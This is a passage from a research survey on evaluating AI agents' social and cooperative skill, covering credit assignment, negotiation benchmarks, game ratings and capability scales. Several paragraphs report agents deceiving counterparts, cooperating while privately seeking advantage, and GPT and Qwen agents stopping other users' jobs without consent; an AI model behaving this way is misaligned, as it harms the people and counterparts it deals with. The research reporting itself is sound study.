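Suppose that three cooks score as follows:

- A alone scores 12, B alone 6 and C alone 0.
- A and B score 24, A and C 18, and B and C 6.
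- All three together score 36.

| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 11 | 5 |

The averages add up to the full team's 36 points. C scores nothing alone but still earns 5, because it makes A more productive.

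The method is less informative when two agents are useful only together. Suppose a team drawn from A, B and C scores 10 if it includes both A and B, and nothing otherwise. The method gives A and B 5 each and C 0. This is a fair way to split a prize, but A's score of 5 is a poor guide to changing the team, because removing A from a team with B loses all 10 points and adding A to a team without B gains nothing.

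The opposite problem arises with agents that can replace each other. If the team needs A and either B or C, A gets 6.67 and the other two get 1.67 each, even though the team could drop one of those two without lowering its score. A manager deciding whom to remove should compare the team's score with and without that agent.

Calculating Shapley values also requires a score for every subgroup, which means 7 scores for three agents and 1,023 for ten. Many games can't start with an empty place, so the evaluator has to fill it with a stand-in, such as an agent that moves at random. Every Shapley value depends on the choice of stand-in.

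### Agents that infer a partner's abilities

A good teammate notices what its partner can't do and takes over that part of the work. *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studies this for programs that differ in computing power, such as how many moves they can look ahead. A stronger program can simulate weaker ones to work out which ability level would have produced its partner's moves, but a weaker program can't simulate a stronger one.

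*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) extends the idea to a series of different tasks with the same partner. A person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry may be unable to lift it or may simply prefer another job. The paper's agent describes a partner by a list of abilities, each present or absent. After every task, it samples possible lists, simulates how the team would have acted under each, and compares the simulations with what happened. It then plans the next task using the abilities that best explain the partner's behaviour.

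In simulated household tasks, the agent identified its partner's abilities after only a few tasks and assigned fewer jobs that the partner could not do. People's abilities were harder to estimate because people often do things in a reasonable but imperfect way. With 225 recorded Overcooked games from 15 people, the estimates improved substantially when the agent compared each game with several plausible plans instead of a single best one. The recordings test how accurate the estimates are, but they can't show whether people would work better with the agent.

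A single average would understate the ability of an agent that adapts to its partner, since the agent knows little about a new partner in their first task together. An evaluator could instead report the normalised score separately for the first task with each partner, the second and so on. If an agent's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 over five tasks with one partner and drops back to 0.5 with the next, the agent has probably learned something about the first partner rather than about the game.

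## How can social skill be told apart from general ability?

Outside purely cooperative tasks, an agent can also do well at the others' expense. In a mixed-motive task such as a negotiation, an agent may get a high payoff because it reasoned well about prices, persuaded the other side, met somebody generous, or lied.

### Four ways to score one deal

Suppose an agent is buying a machine for a user who values it at $100 and has told the agent to pay at most $85. The seller can make the machine for $60, or for $40 if the buyer accepts a later delivery date, which makes no difference to the user. Three agents each negotiate with this seller.

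| Agent | Deal | Own payoff | Seller's payoff | Group's payoff | Effect on the seller | Paid at most $85? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $65, early delivery | 35 | 5 | 40 | −15 | Yes |
| Y | $70, late delivery | 30 | 30 | 60 | +10 | Yes |
| Z | $85, early delivery | 15 | 25 | 40 | +5 | Yes |

The effect on the seller is the seller's payoff minus the $20 it would get from a typical buyer, so it depends on which buyer counts as typical. All three agents achieve their user's goal. X gets the highest payoff for itself, while Y produces the highest payoff for the seller and the highest combined payoff. Only Y found the later delivery date, which is arguably the best sign of skill here, but a test that measured only each agent's own payoff would rank Y second.

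All four scores together can't show how X got its low price. It may have worked out the seller's costs, or it may have invented a rival offer. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that an agent that reaches its goal by confusing the other side has not shown the same competence as one that coordinates openly. To tell the two methods apart, an evaluator has to examine the agent's actions as well as its scores.

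In the deception game in *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent has information that the others lack, and some of the others may end up in a deadly room. Over 392 runs, the informed agent's own outcome hardly varied with how it behaved towards the others, so its payoff reveals almost nothing about that behaviour.

### Ability profiles in Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a test suite from Google DeepMind, places agents with unfamiliar agents in small two-dimensional worlds. The agents under test, called the focal population, share the world with a background population of ready-made agents, which stays the same for every entry. A world and its background population form a scenario, so each scenario is one line-up in a weighted sum like that of Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo.

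The score is the average reward per focal agent, rescaled so that 0 matches the worst baseline and 1 the best. The background agents' rewards don't count, so an entry can score well by exploiting those agents.

Twenty-three teams took part in a Melting Pot contest, which ended by testing their entries on 51 scenarios that the developers had not seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which social abilities the entries had. The contest's organisers had labelled each scenario with its demands, such as following a convention or returning favours. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the 16 demands, dropping duplicates and any that were not associated with lower scores.

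Their method, a measurement layout, estimates an ability between 0 and 1 for each demand, plus a "base chance" ρ that stands in for every demand a scenario does not make. The predicted score is the product of seven factors:

predicted score = Π_j (θ_j if the scenario makes demand j, otherwise ρ)

Because the factors multiply, a strong ability cannot fully make up for a weak one. Multiplying the published estimates for two entries shows how the profiles work.

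| Entry | Base chance | Convention following | Predicted score, no demands | Predicted score, convention following only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry from team 2 | 0.853 | 0.351 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| One entry from team 4 | 0.811 | 0.700 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The team 2 entry should do better in scenarios that make none of the seven demands, and the team 4 entry should do better in scenarios where agents must follow a convention.

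Across the contest, high-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some low-scoring entries were better at following conventions and returning favours. Much of the top entries' success therefore seems to have come from scenarios that did not require these abilities. This is supported by the contest's report, which describes the winner as a set of hand-written rules tailored to particular worlds.

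The profiles are less certain. For most entries, the method predicted scores better than the entry's average did, but slightly worse than two general-purpose prediction programs. Tešić and colleagues report profiles only for entries where the method explained more than a quarter of the variance. They also held back blocks of five episodes, rather than whole scenarios, for checking, so the programs had usually seen other episodes of the same scenario. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well scores could be predicted in new scenarios. Since some demands occur in only a few scenarios, a low value for an ability may also partly reflect a difficult map.

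### Which behaviour goes with winning?

Another approach is to measure what agents do during a game. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) had eight language models play 928 games with two to five players. There were five types of game: forming a coalition, agreeing on a schedule, sharing a limited resource, making and breaking alliances in a fight, and choosing the highest number that nobody else chose. In each round, the players exchanged messages in pairs, privately predicted one another's actions, and then acted.

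One bad player can lower everyone's score, including its own, and comparing the players within that game would not reveal the harm. Shoresh and colleagues therefore also compared models that had played the same game separately against identical opponents.

When the models could not communicate, the differences between them shrank considerably. If the strongest models had won only by analysing the rules better, they should have kept more of their lead. But some of the games may depend more on luck without communication, which would also shrink the differences.

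Shoresh and colleagues then used seven behavioural measures to explain who did better in each match:

- Theory of mind is how accurately a player predicts the others' actions.
- Transparency is how accurately the others predict the player's actions.
- Influence is how much a player's messages change the others' reasoning and decisions.
- Amenability is how much the others' messages change the player's own.
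- Assertiveness is how much a player's choices cost the others, such as the share of the common resource it takes.
- Planning and learning are how far the player's private reasoning looks ahead and how well it draws lessons from earlier rounds.

Another language model, GPT-5 mini, rated influence, amenability, planning and learning from 0 to 3. The table shows how well different kinds of information separated winners from losers. The AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen win a higher probability than a randomly chosen loss, so guessing scores 0.5.

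| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| One Elo rating per model | 0.67 |
| Elo ratings adjusted for each type of game | 0.69 |
| Behavioural measures, same weights in every game | 0.75 |
| Behavioural measures, separate weights for each game | 0.82 |

For the last two rows, the researchers left two models out of each fit and tested that fit on matches involving those two models, so the result does not come from recognising particular models. Influence and transparency mattered most, followed by learning (adaptability) and assertiveness, while theory of mind and planning mattered least. Players who were easily influenced did worse.

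The comparison with Elo is not quite fair, because a rating can be used to predict a match before it starts, while the behavioural measures come from the match itself. Influence may also be partly a result of winning, since other players have good reason to listen to whoever is ahead.

The low importance of theory of mind is harder to interpret. In a two-player game, one player's score for theory of mind is also the other's score for transparency. If A predicts 70% of B's actions and B predicts 60% of A's, A leads by ten points on theory of mind and trails by ten on transparency. Two-player games can't separate the effects of the two, so the evidence that theory of mind matters little has to come from the larger games.

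The ratings by GPT-5 mini are rough too. A second language model gave the same score 54% of the time and was within one point 81% of the time. Two judges picking evenly at random from the four scores would match 25% of the time and be within one point 62.5% of the time.

Transparency probably helps in some settings and hurts in others. It makes a player easier to coordinate with, but *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) warns that transparency and agreeableness leave an agent exploitable when it bargains for a user. Shoresh and colleagues found that assertiveness, too, was associated with better results in some games and worse in others.

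A model can also score well on a theory-of-mind test because its goals resemble the other party's, rather than because it understands them. *Mind or Message?* (2026) asked language models what the other party in a negotiation cared about most, keeping the transcript the same and changing only the model's own payoffs. Models answered correctly 66.6% of the time when their payoffs matched the other party's and 51.6% when they were the inverse. A model that reads the transcript properly should give the same answer in both cases. A test in which the players have similar goals will therefore overstate how well they understand each other.

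### Do generally abler models have more social skill?

Larger and more capable models do not always win social games, which is evidence that social skill is not just general ability. He et al. found that in bluffing games, the small model Gemma3-4B ranked third of ten, while the much larger Gemma3-27B came last. They suggest that current training improves general reasoning more than strategic play.

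In the supply-chain bargaining studied in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), by contrast, more capable models realised more of the possible gains from trade and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off. General ability probably matters more here because working out which contract is worth signing takes calculation.

*M3-BENCH* (2026) separates reasoning from communication more directly. The reasoning models it tested scored well on private deliberation but often failed to turn it into effective messages. It also found that some models cooperated while privately looking for a chance to take advantage, which would not have been visible from their results alone.

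### Who plays the other side, and who judges?

Many tests now use open-ended conversation, where no set rules define a good result. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents 90 scenarios in which two agents play characters with private goals. In one, two friends are camping on a cold night, and one wants to keep the only blanket while the other wants to share it.

GPT-4 scored each agent on seven dimensions, including achieving the goal, preserving the relationship, keeping secrets and gaining materially. An agent that refuses to share the blanket can score high on its goal and low on the relationship. GPT-4's scores were a reasonable substitute for people's on goals, relationships and material gains, but less so on the other dimensions. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested. The models played each other and were strongly influenced by their partners, so a good score could partly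 reflect an accommodating partner.

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) uses the same counterpart for every model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash with fixed settings. The model under test either arranges a meeting or buys a product for a user. The benchmark needs no judge to score the result, because it knows both sides' preferences. For a purchase, the score is

outcome optimality = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

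With limits of $100 and $60, X's price of $65 would score 0.875 and Z's price of $85 would score 0.375, although both achieved the user's goal.

The models almost always closed a deal, but their outcome scores in the purchases were all close to 0, meaning the seller got nearly all the gains. Microsoft Research also scores "due diligence", the share of the agent's decisions that match those of a simple program written to represent a competent negotiator. In the purchases, GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both outcome and due diligence in 95% of tasks. The three newer models usually negotiated diligently but still got a poor price. Telling GPT-5.4 to seek the best outcome for its user raised its outcome score by 0.21 for meetings and 0.12 for purchases, so part of the problem was the model's goal.

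Asking users whether they are satisfied might miss such failures. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) cites field trials in which better models got better prices, but users didn't notice the difference.

The two sides' preferences in the test are exact opposites, so an agent like Y can't earn credit for finding an arrangement that suits both. A good negotiator may also score lower on diligence for choosing moves that differ from the simple program's.

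A language model playing the counterpart may respond differently to the same offer. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) therefore uses a program to set the counterpart's prices and determine when it accepts or leaves, and uses GPT-5.2 only to put these decisions into words. Every agent faces the same settings and random draws. Each agent must also state its beliefs about the counterpart, so the evaluator can score its understanding separately from the price it negotiates. However, agents can't demonstrate persuasion if the program responds only to their offers.

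### Missing replies that looked like choices

Even a sensible test can produce false findings if the software records the wrong moves. In March 2026, Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun released a study of seven language models playing strategic games. They later checked the results against the raw transcripts and withdrew several of the main ones (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*).

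The study limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text). Some reasoning models reached this limit before answering, so the software entered a fixed move instead.

| Game | Empty replies from Kimi K2 | What the software recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | 1,274 of 1,280 | An honest claim or an underclaim, never a bluff |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 1,498 of 1,920 | Defection |

Kimi K2 therefore appeared honest in one game and treacherous in the other, although it had mostly said nothing. In an auction, the software replaced unusable replies with the bid that theory recommends, so the model looked like an expert.

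The errors also changed the other models' ratings. In the bluffing game, easy wins against silent players raised those ratings by 43 to 176 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the false defections lowered them by 116 to 144 points.

The original study reported a trade-off between empathic and adversarial skill, with a correlation of −0.95. After the correction, only four models had enough valid replies to compare skill at judging a partner's confidence with skill at bluffing. The correlation was −0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to +0.85, so the data can't show whether the trade-off exists.

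The auction was supposed to show that the social games measured more than general strategic ability. In the first version, auction results had almost no correlation with the social ratings, which seemed to confirm this. The corrected correlations were between 0.34 and 0.43 in magnitude, but with only six models, none was statistically significant. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew that claim too.

The first version also wrongly reported that models stopped bluffing when the researchers described the same game in plainer terms, because the analysis had treated missing records as a bluff rate of zero. The corrected rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 59% under all three wordings, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 8% to at least 65%. A bluff rate from a single wording may therefore be weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

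The obvious remedy is to record missing replies as missing and publish their number. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now rate a model on a skill only if at least half of its moves are valid. This threshold may still be too lenient, because a model is most likely to run out of space on decisions it finds hard, so the remaining moves would come mostly from easier ones.

### One agent or a team

Social skill also matters when the other agents are copies of the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

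No program could do both. The test set had 28 cases among 100 patients, treatment cost $4,000, and discharge cost $500, so catching 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. A second task, recommending news articles, involved a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's.

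| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

The teams with lower safety scores also had lower costs or more views, so they had mostly chosen differently between the two goals. Their lower scores are not evidence that they were worse at programming.

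Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers in a team kept to their own part of the work, so they were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and fix it. Across the models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task was 24 points. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the advantage to 4 points, so they accounted for 84% of the gap.

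That figure shows an association, and the language model that labelled the behaviours had each run's final result when it did so. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained the gap only for Opus 4.7. The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence. The most reliable remedy on both tasks was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety document. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help.

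### When each agent serves a different user

The members of those teams shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different user but drew on the same resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator serving everybody. The results for Claude Opus 5, when team members could exchange messages, were:

| Task | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
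|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Merging software changes before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent patients, facts spread over several calls | Successful bookings | 85% | 70% |
| Booking urgent patients, all facts in one call | Successful bookings | 83% | 71% |

Under the computing budget, larger teams had more members who never acted. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that acted at all fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

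GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total value, so a score based only on the total would reward it despite the harm to individual users.

The coordinator has an advantage unrelated to social skill because it receives every user's request directly. But missing information explains only part of the gap. When Opus 5 teams failed to book patients with scattered facts in time, the agent handling the case had all the relevant facts 57% of the time. Clearer instructions about urgent bookings raised the teams' success across both kinds of booking from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Much of the apparent failure to coordinate was evidently poor prioritisation.

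### What a test of one agent can say about a group

A test of one agent can show whether it can do its part of the work. If the evaluator scripts the agent's teammates, the test can also show how it responds to those particular teammates. Predicting how well a group will perform is harder, because the result depends on how the members' choices fit together.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) demonstrates this with groups of nine identical agents. Each agent could send a request to A, send one to B, or wait. A group completed all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two went to B. The researchers added a number to each agent's prompt. In one condition all nine agents saw the same number, and in the other they saw different numbers.

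With the model Sol, agents sent almost the same total number of requests to A in both conditions, 160 and 158 out of 216. When a group's members all saw the same number, they tended to make the same choice, and none of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs, compared with nine groups when the numbers differed. Testing the agents one at a time would have given nearly the same average for both conditions and would not have shown this difference in group results.

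To learn how a group will behave, an evaluator has to test it at its intended size, with its intended roles and means of communication. Even then, the result may not apply to other tasks. For example, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between one agent and a team on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task.

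## Can a general capability score predict results against given agents?

Nobody can test every group of agents at its intended size, or even every pair. Game Arena's 39 language models form 741 pairs in each game, and adding another model would create 39 more pairs. Evaluators would therefore like to predict match results from benchmark scores they already have. To do this, they need a general capability score, a single number that summarises an agent's performance over many tasks, and a rule for predicting results in a particular game from that number.

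### Where a general score comes from

A prominent general score for language models is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic curve, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took several of the same benchmarks connect those that took none in common, much as shared opponents connect chess players who have never met.

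WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, fixes the scale with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 85% and 93% on WinoGrande. The published index uses different units.

A formula that uses one number per model predicts scores on ordinary benchmarks fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. But some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark with images.

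The order of the models also seems fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simple Rasch model to a different collection of results and got a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's index over 74 models. The size of the gaps between models' scores is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the index isn't tied to an outside quantity, such as the time a person takes to do a task.

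According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index draws on five groups of benchmarks: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. No group is specifically for play against other agents, so how well the index predicts results in games remains an open question.

### The logit gap

The simplest method needs only one benchmark. Take the logit of each agent's accuracy and subtract:

gap = logit(A's accuracy) − logit(B's accuracy)

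| Rise in accuracy | Odds of a correct answer | Rise in logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1:1 to 1.2:1 | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 9:1 to 19:1 | 0.75 |
| 98% to 99% | 49:1 to 99:1 | 0.70 |

Going from 90% to 95% counts for almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. The first change halves the number of errors, while the second removes a tenth of them.

To predict a match, the evaluator then assumes that

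logit of A winning = a + b × gap

Here a is any advantage A gets from its role, and b is how strongly general capability affects the result. Suppose A scores 95% on the benchmark, B scores 90% and neither role has an advantage. A's chance of winning is 59% if b is 0.5, 68% if b is 1 and 82% if b is 2. If b is 1, the benchmark logits can be used as Bradley–Terry strengths, but there is no reason to expect b to be 1. The evaluator has to estimate a and b from real matches.

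*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) found that language models' attacks on other models succeed less often as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker.

The value of b also depends on the benchmark. If all its questions are equally hard, two agents that differ by one unit of ability have a logit gap of 1. But if half the questions have a difficulty of 0 and half have a difficulty of 4, agents with abilities of 2 and 3 score 50% and 61%, a logit gap of only 0.45. An evaluator who switches benchmarks must therefore estimate b again.

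Near the top of the scale, the logit gap is very sensitive to luck and to faulty questions. On a test of 100 questions, rising from 95 correct answers to 97 adds as much to the logit as rising from 50 to 63. A perfect score has an infinite logit. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which builds its own capability scale, keeps the numbers finite by treating any accuracy above 99.5% as 99.5% and any below 0.5% as 0.5%. This makes all models above the upper limit look equal. Multiple-choice tests also have a problem at the bottom of the scale, since an agent that guesses among four options scores about 25%.

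### A separate map for each role

The logit-gap formula assumes that extra capability is worth the same at every level. In many games it is worth nothing to very weak players, who lose whatever they do, and nothing to players who are already perfect. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, therefore turn a general score g into a role-specific rating that is flat, then rises, then is flat again:

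- E(g) = E₁ if g is at or below a threshold g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α × (g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E(g) = E₂ if g is at or above g₂

The slope α is (E₂ − E₁) / (g₂ − g₁), so the four numbers g₁, g₂, E₁ and E₂ define the map for one role. Suppose the rating is 800 for general scores up to 900, rises by 1.5 for each additional point of general score up to 1300, and stays constant after that. Agents with general scores of 850, 1100 and 1500 then have ratings of 800, 1100 and 1400 in this role. The usual Elo formula converts the difference between two agents' ratings, each in its own role, into a chance of winning.

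Engels and colleagues tested this shape on a game called Counting-to-21. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who says "16" can win on their next turn, because the opponent must say a number from 17 to 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are winning numbers too, so the first player can always win by starting with 1.

Engels and colleagues had language models read the rules of a game and write programs, which then played each other. They took each model's general score from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The programs' ratings were flat for models with the lowest general scores, rose across the middle of the range, and levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit this curve well. Engels and colleagues suggest this may be because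 votes reflect what people like as well as how capable a model is.

Counting-to-21 is a favourable case because it has a perfect strategy that fits in a line of code, so the ratings were bound to level off once several models found it. The result is weaker evidence that the middle part is a straight line, and Engels and colleagues call the straight line a simplification.

### When both sides improve

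In other games, Engels and colleagues found that the slope differed between roles. An invented game of hide-and-seek shows why this matters. In the range where both maps are straight lines, let

seeker's rating = 1000 + 0.5 × (g − 1000)

hider's rating = 900 + (g − 1000)

| General score of both agents | Seeker's rating | Hider's rating | Seeker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1000 | 900 | 64% |
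| 1200 | 1100 | 1100 | 50% |
| 1400 | 1200 | 1300 | 36% |

The seeker at 1400 is better at seeking than the one at 1000, and would find a hider from the bottom of the scale 85% of the time. But the hiders it now faces have improved at hiding faster than it has improved at seeking. The result has reversed even though both sides' general scores rose equally, so a rising general score need not mean rising success.

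To keep winning 64% of the time, the seeker must raise its general score by two points for every point the hider gains. When the hider is at 1400, the seeker needs 1800. The logit-gap formula could not predict this, because the gap is zero in every row of the table, so the formula would give the same result each time.

### Matching abilities to demands

A general score can also mislead because games require different abilities. On Game Arena's overall leaderboard, Plomecka and colleagues rank Gemini 3.1 Pro 10th of 39 models and GPT-5.6 Luna 33rd. In poker, Luna ranks 7th of the 28 models that played and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks 27th. Luna's expected score against Gemini is 33% based on the overall ratings but 74% based on the poker ratings.

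One remedy is to replace the single number with a profile of abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, do this for single test questions. They have 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. A language model uses written rubrics to give each question a level on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. An agent's results on many such questions then give its ability on each scale. Their example has four scales:

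| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

The agent's average ability is well above the question's average demand, but the profile predicts failure because the question needs level 4 on the second scale and the agent has only level 2. The profile also explains the failure, which a single score cannot do.

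Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. To predict results, they trained a small program on the demand levels instead of comparing the profiles directly. It predicted success on individual questions better than programs that used the question's text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

One of the scales is "mind modelling and social cognition". In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this test may be level 4. A fixed level makes sense for it because Sally and Anne are characters in a story and always behave the same way.

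Plomecka and colleagues use a similar method for games. Fifteen AI researchers rated the games they knew on six demands, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Four of the demands are shown here.

| Game | Planning | Hidden information | Social reasoning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.93 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Poker | 2.93 | 4.93 | 4.07 | 0.80 |
| Bargaining | 2.14 | 4.14 | 4.14 | 1.14 |
| Word Association | 1.22 | 3.11 | 3.89 | 4.56 |

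Neither method adjusts a game's social level for the opponent, so poker has a level of 4.07 whoever is playing. A player whose opponent folds every hand needs no social reasoning and can simply keep betting, while an opponent who bluffs and adapts may raise the demand above 4.07. An evaluator could rate each game for each type of opponent, but would then have to choose and describe the opponents, which the general scales were meant to make unnecessary.

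Game Arena's ability profiles are also more useful as descriptions than as predictions. Plomecka and colleagues calculate each ability score from match results, giving more weight to games that demand more of that ability. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks at or near the top on all six abilities, including spatial reasoning, yet it comes last in Dots and Boxes, which has a spatial demand of 4.00. Its high score for handling hidden information includes no poker results, because it has not played Game Arena's poker.

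In the Melting Pot profiles, by contrast, each scenario's demands already include the company, because its background agents are fixed.

### How well does a general score predict games?

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the most direct tests. A program generated 50 new two-player card games with betting, and twelve language models played more than 40,000 matches. The researchers measured each model's strength by its average chip lead, corrected for its opponents, and compared these strengths with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) scores.

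Across the eleven models, the rank correlation was 0.75. A general leaderboard can therefore separate strong players from weak ones, but most of the correlation comes from the gap between the six strongest models and the rest.

| Model | Rank on LMArena | Rank in the 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 1 |
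| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 5 |

Among these six models, the rank correlation is −0.37. This is weak evidence of a negative relationship, because there are only six models, their LMArena scores are within 30 points of each other and their game results overlap. But using LMArena to pick a winner among the top models would have worked no better than guessing.

Results from other games predicted the models' strength in new games much better than LMArena scores did. Shadarevian and colleagues had ten of the models play six further games: three card games without ordinary betting rounds, a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. Average strength in these games had a rank correlation of 0.95 with strength in the original 50 games and 0.72 with LMArena scores. This suggests that the models have a fairly general skill at two-player games that a general leaderboard only partly measures. For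 any single new game, the correlation with the original 50 was lower, between 0.66 and 0.88.

The value of that skill varied from game to game. The best and worst models were 1.8 chips per game apart in the third of the 50 games where the best action depended least on how the rest of the deal would unfold, and 5.0 chips apart in the third where it depended most. Higher stakes explain part of the difference, but it is still a reason not to use one slope for every game. Results also reached a ceiling in 27 games for which a computer could work out perfect play. The five strongest models broke even against a perfect opponent in those games, while the three weakest lost about 0.9 chips per deal.

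Some experiments used opponents that were not language models. Three models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and a computer played them exactly as written. When the players did not know the strategy they faced, each extra chip of tournament strength was associated with about 0.9 more chips against these strategies, though the 95% interval was wide, from 0.24 to 1.58. Tournament strength therefore seems to carry over to opponents that are not language models.

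Telling a model its opponent's strategy raised its lead by another 0.72 chips per game on average. This is slightly more than the difference between GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the twelve models, and Gemma 4 31B, which came eighth. A forecast based only on capability leaves out what the players know about each other.

In some games, models with higher general scores may do worse. For games where players choose at the same time from a table of payoffs, He and colleagues report that Gemma3-4B ranked second of ten and the larger Gemma3-12B ranked last. Their 166-point rating gap implies an expected score of about 72% for the smaller model in a direct match. If the larger model has the higher general score, as seems likely, no function that always rises with the general score can fit both models' ratings.

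### Units, few models and long extrapolations

The units of a general score are arbitrary, but they matter little for prediction. Doubling every score halves the fitted slope and leaves the predictions unchanged.

Stretching one part of the capability scale more than another turns a straight line into a curve. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the intervals between scores on Epoch AI's index depend on the curve it assumes, and that without this assumption the data show only the order of the models. Whether a rating rises in a straight line with general capability therefore depends partly on the choice of capability scale.

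The reversal in the hide-and-seek example doesn't depend on the scale. The seeker is ahead at the lowest of the three capability levels and the hider at the highest, whatever numbers we give those levels. The scale does matter when an evaluator extends the lines beyond the agents in the data.

Hernández-Orallo proposes measuring ability in bits, on a scale with a true zero, using the test of number and word sequences described earlier. The results correlate at 0.76 with Epoch AI's index. Such a scale would give the general score a clearer meaning, but ratings in a particular game need not rise linearly with bits either.

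A flat–rising–flat map has four free parameters for each role, so hide-and-seek needs eight. With results from only ten models, such a map can fit well by chance. For example, Ho and colleagues used single benchmarks to predict how long a task each model could complete. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, explained 97% of the variation, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a task-length result. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data to check, the median was 62%.

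Extrapolation is even riskier, because the data may not show where a curve will level off. Suppose we have tested hiders only up to a general score of 1300, and hiding does not improve beyond that point because there are no better hiding places. A hider with a higher general score would then still have a hiding rating of 1200.

| General score of both agents | Seeker wins, if the hider's line continues | Seeker wins, if it levels off at 1300 |
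|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 43% | 43% |
| 1400 | 36% | 50% |
| 1600 | 24% | 64% |

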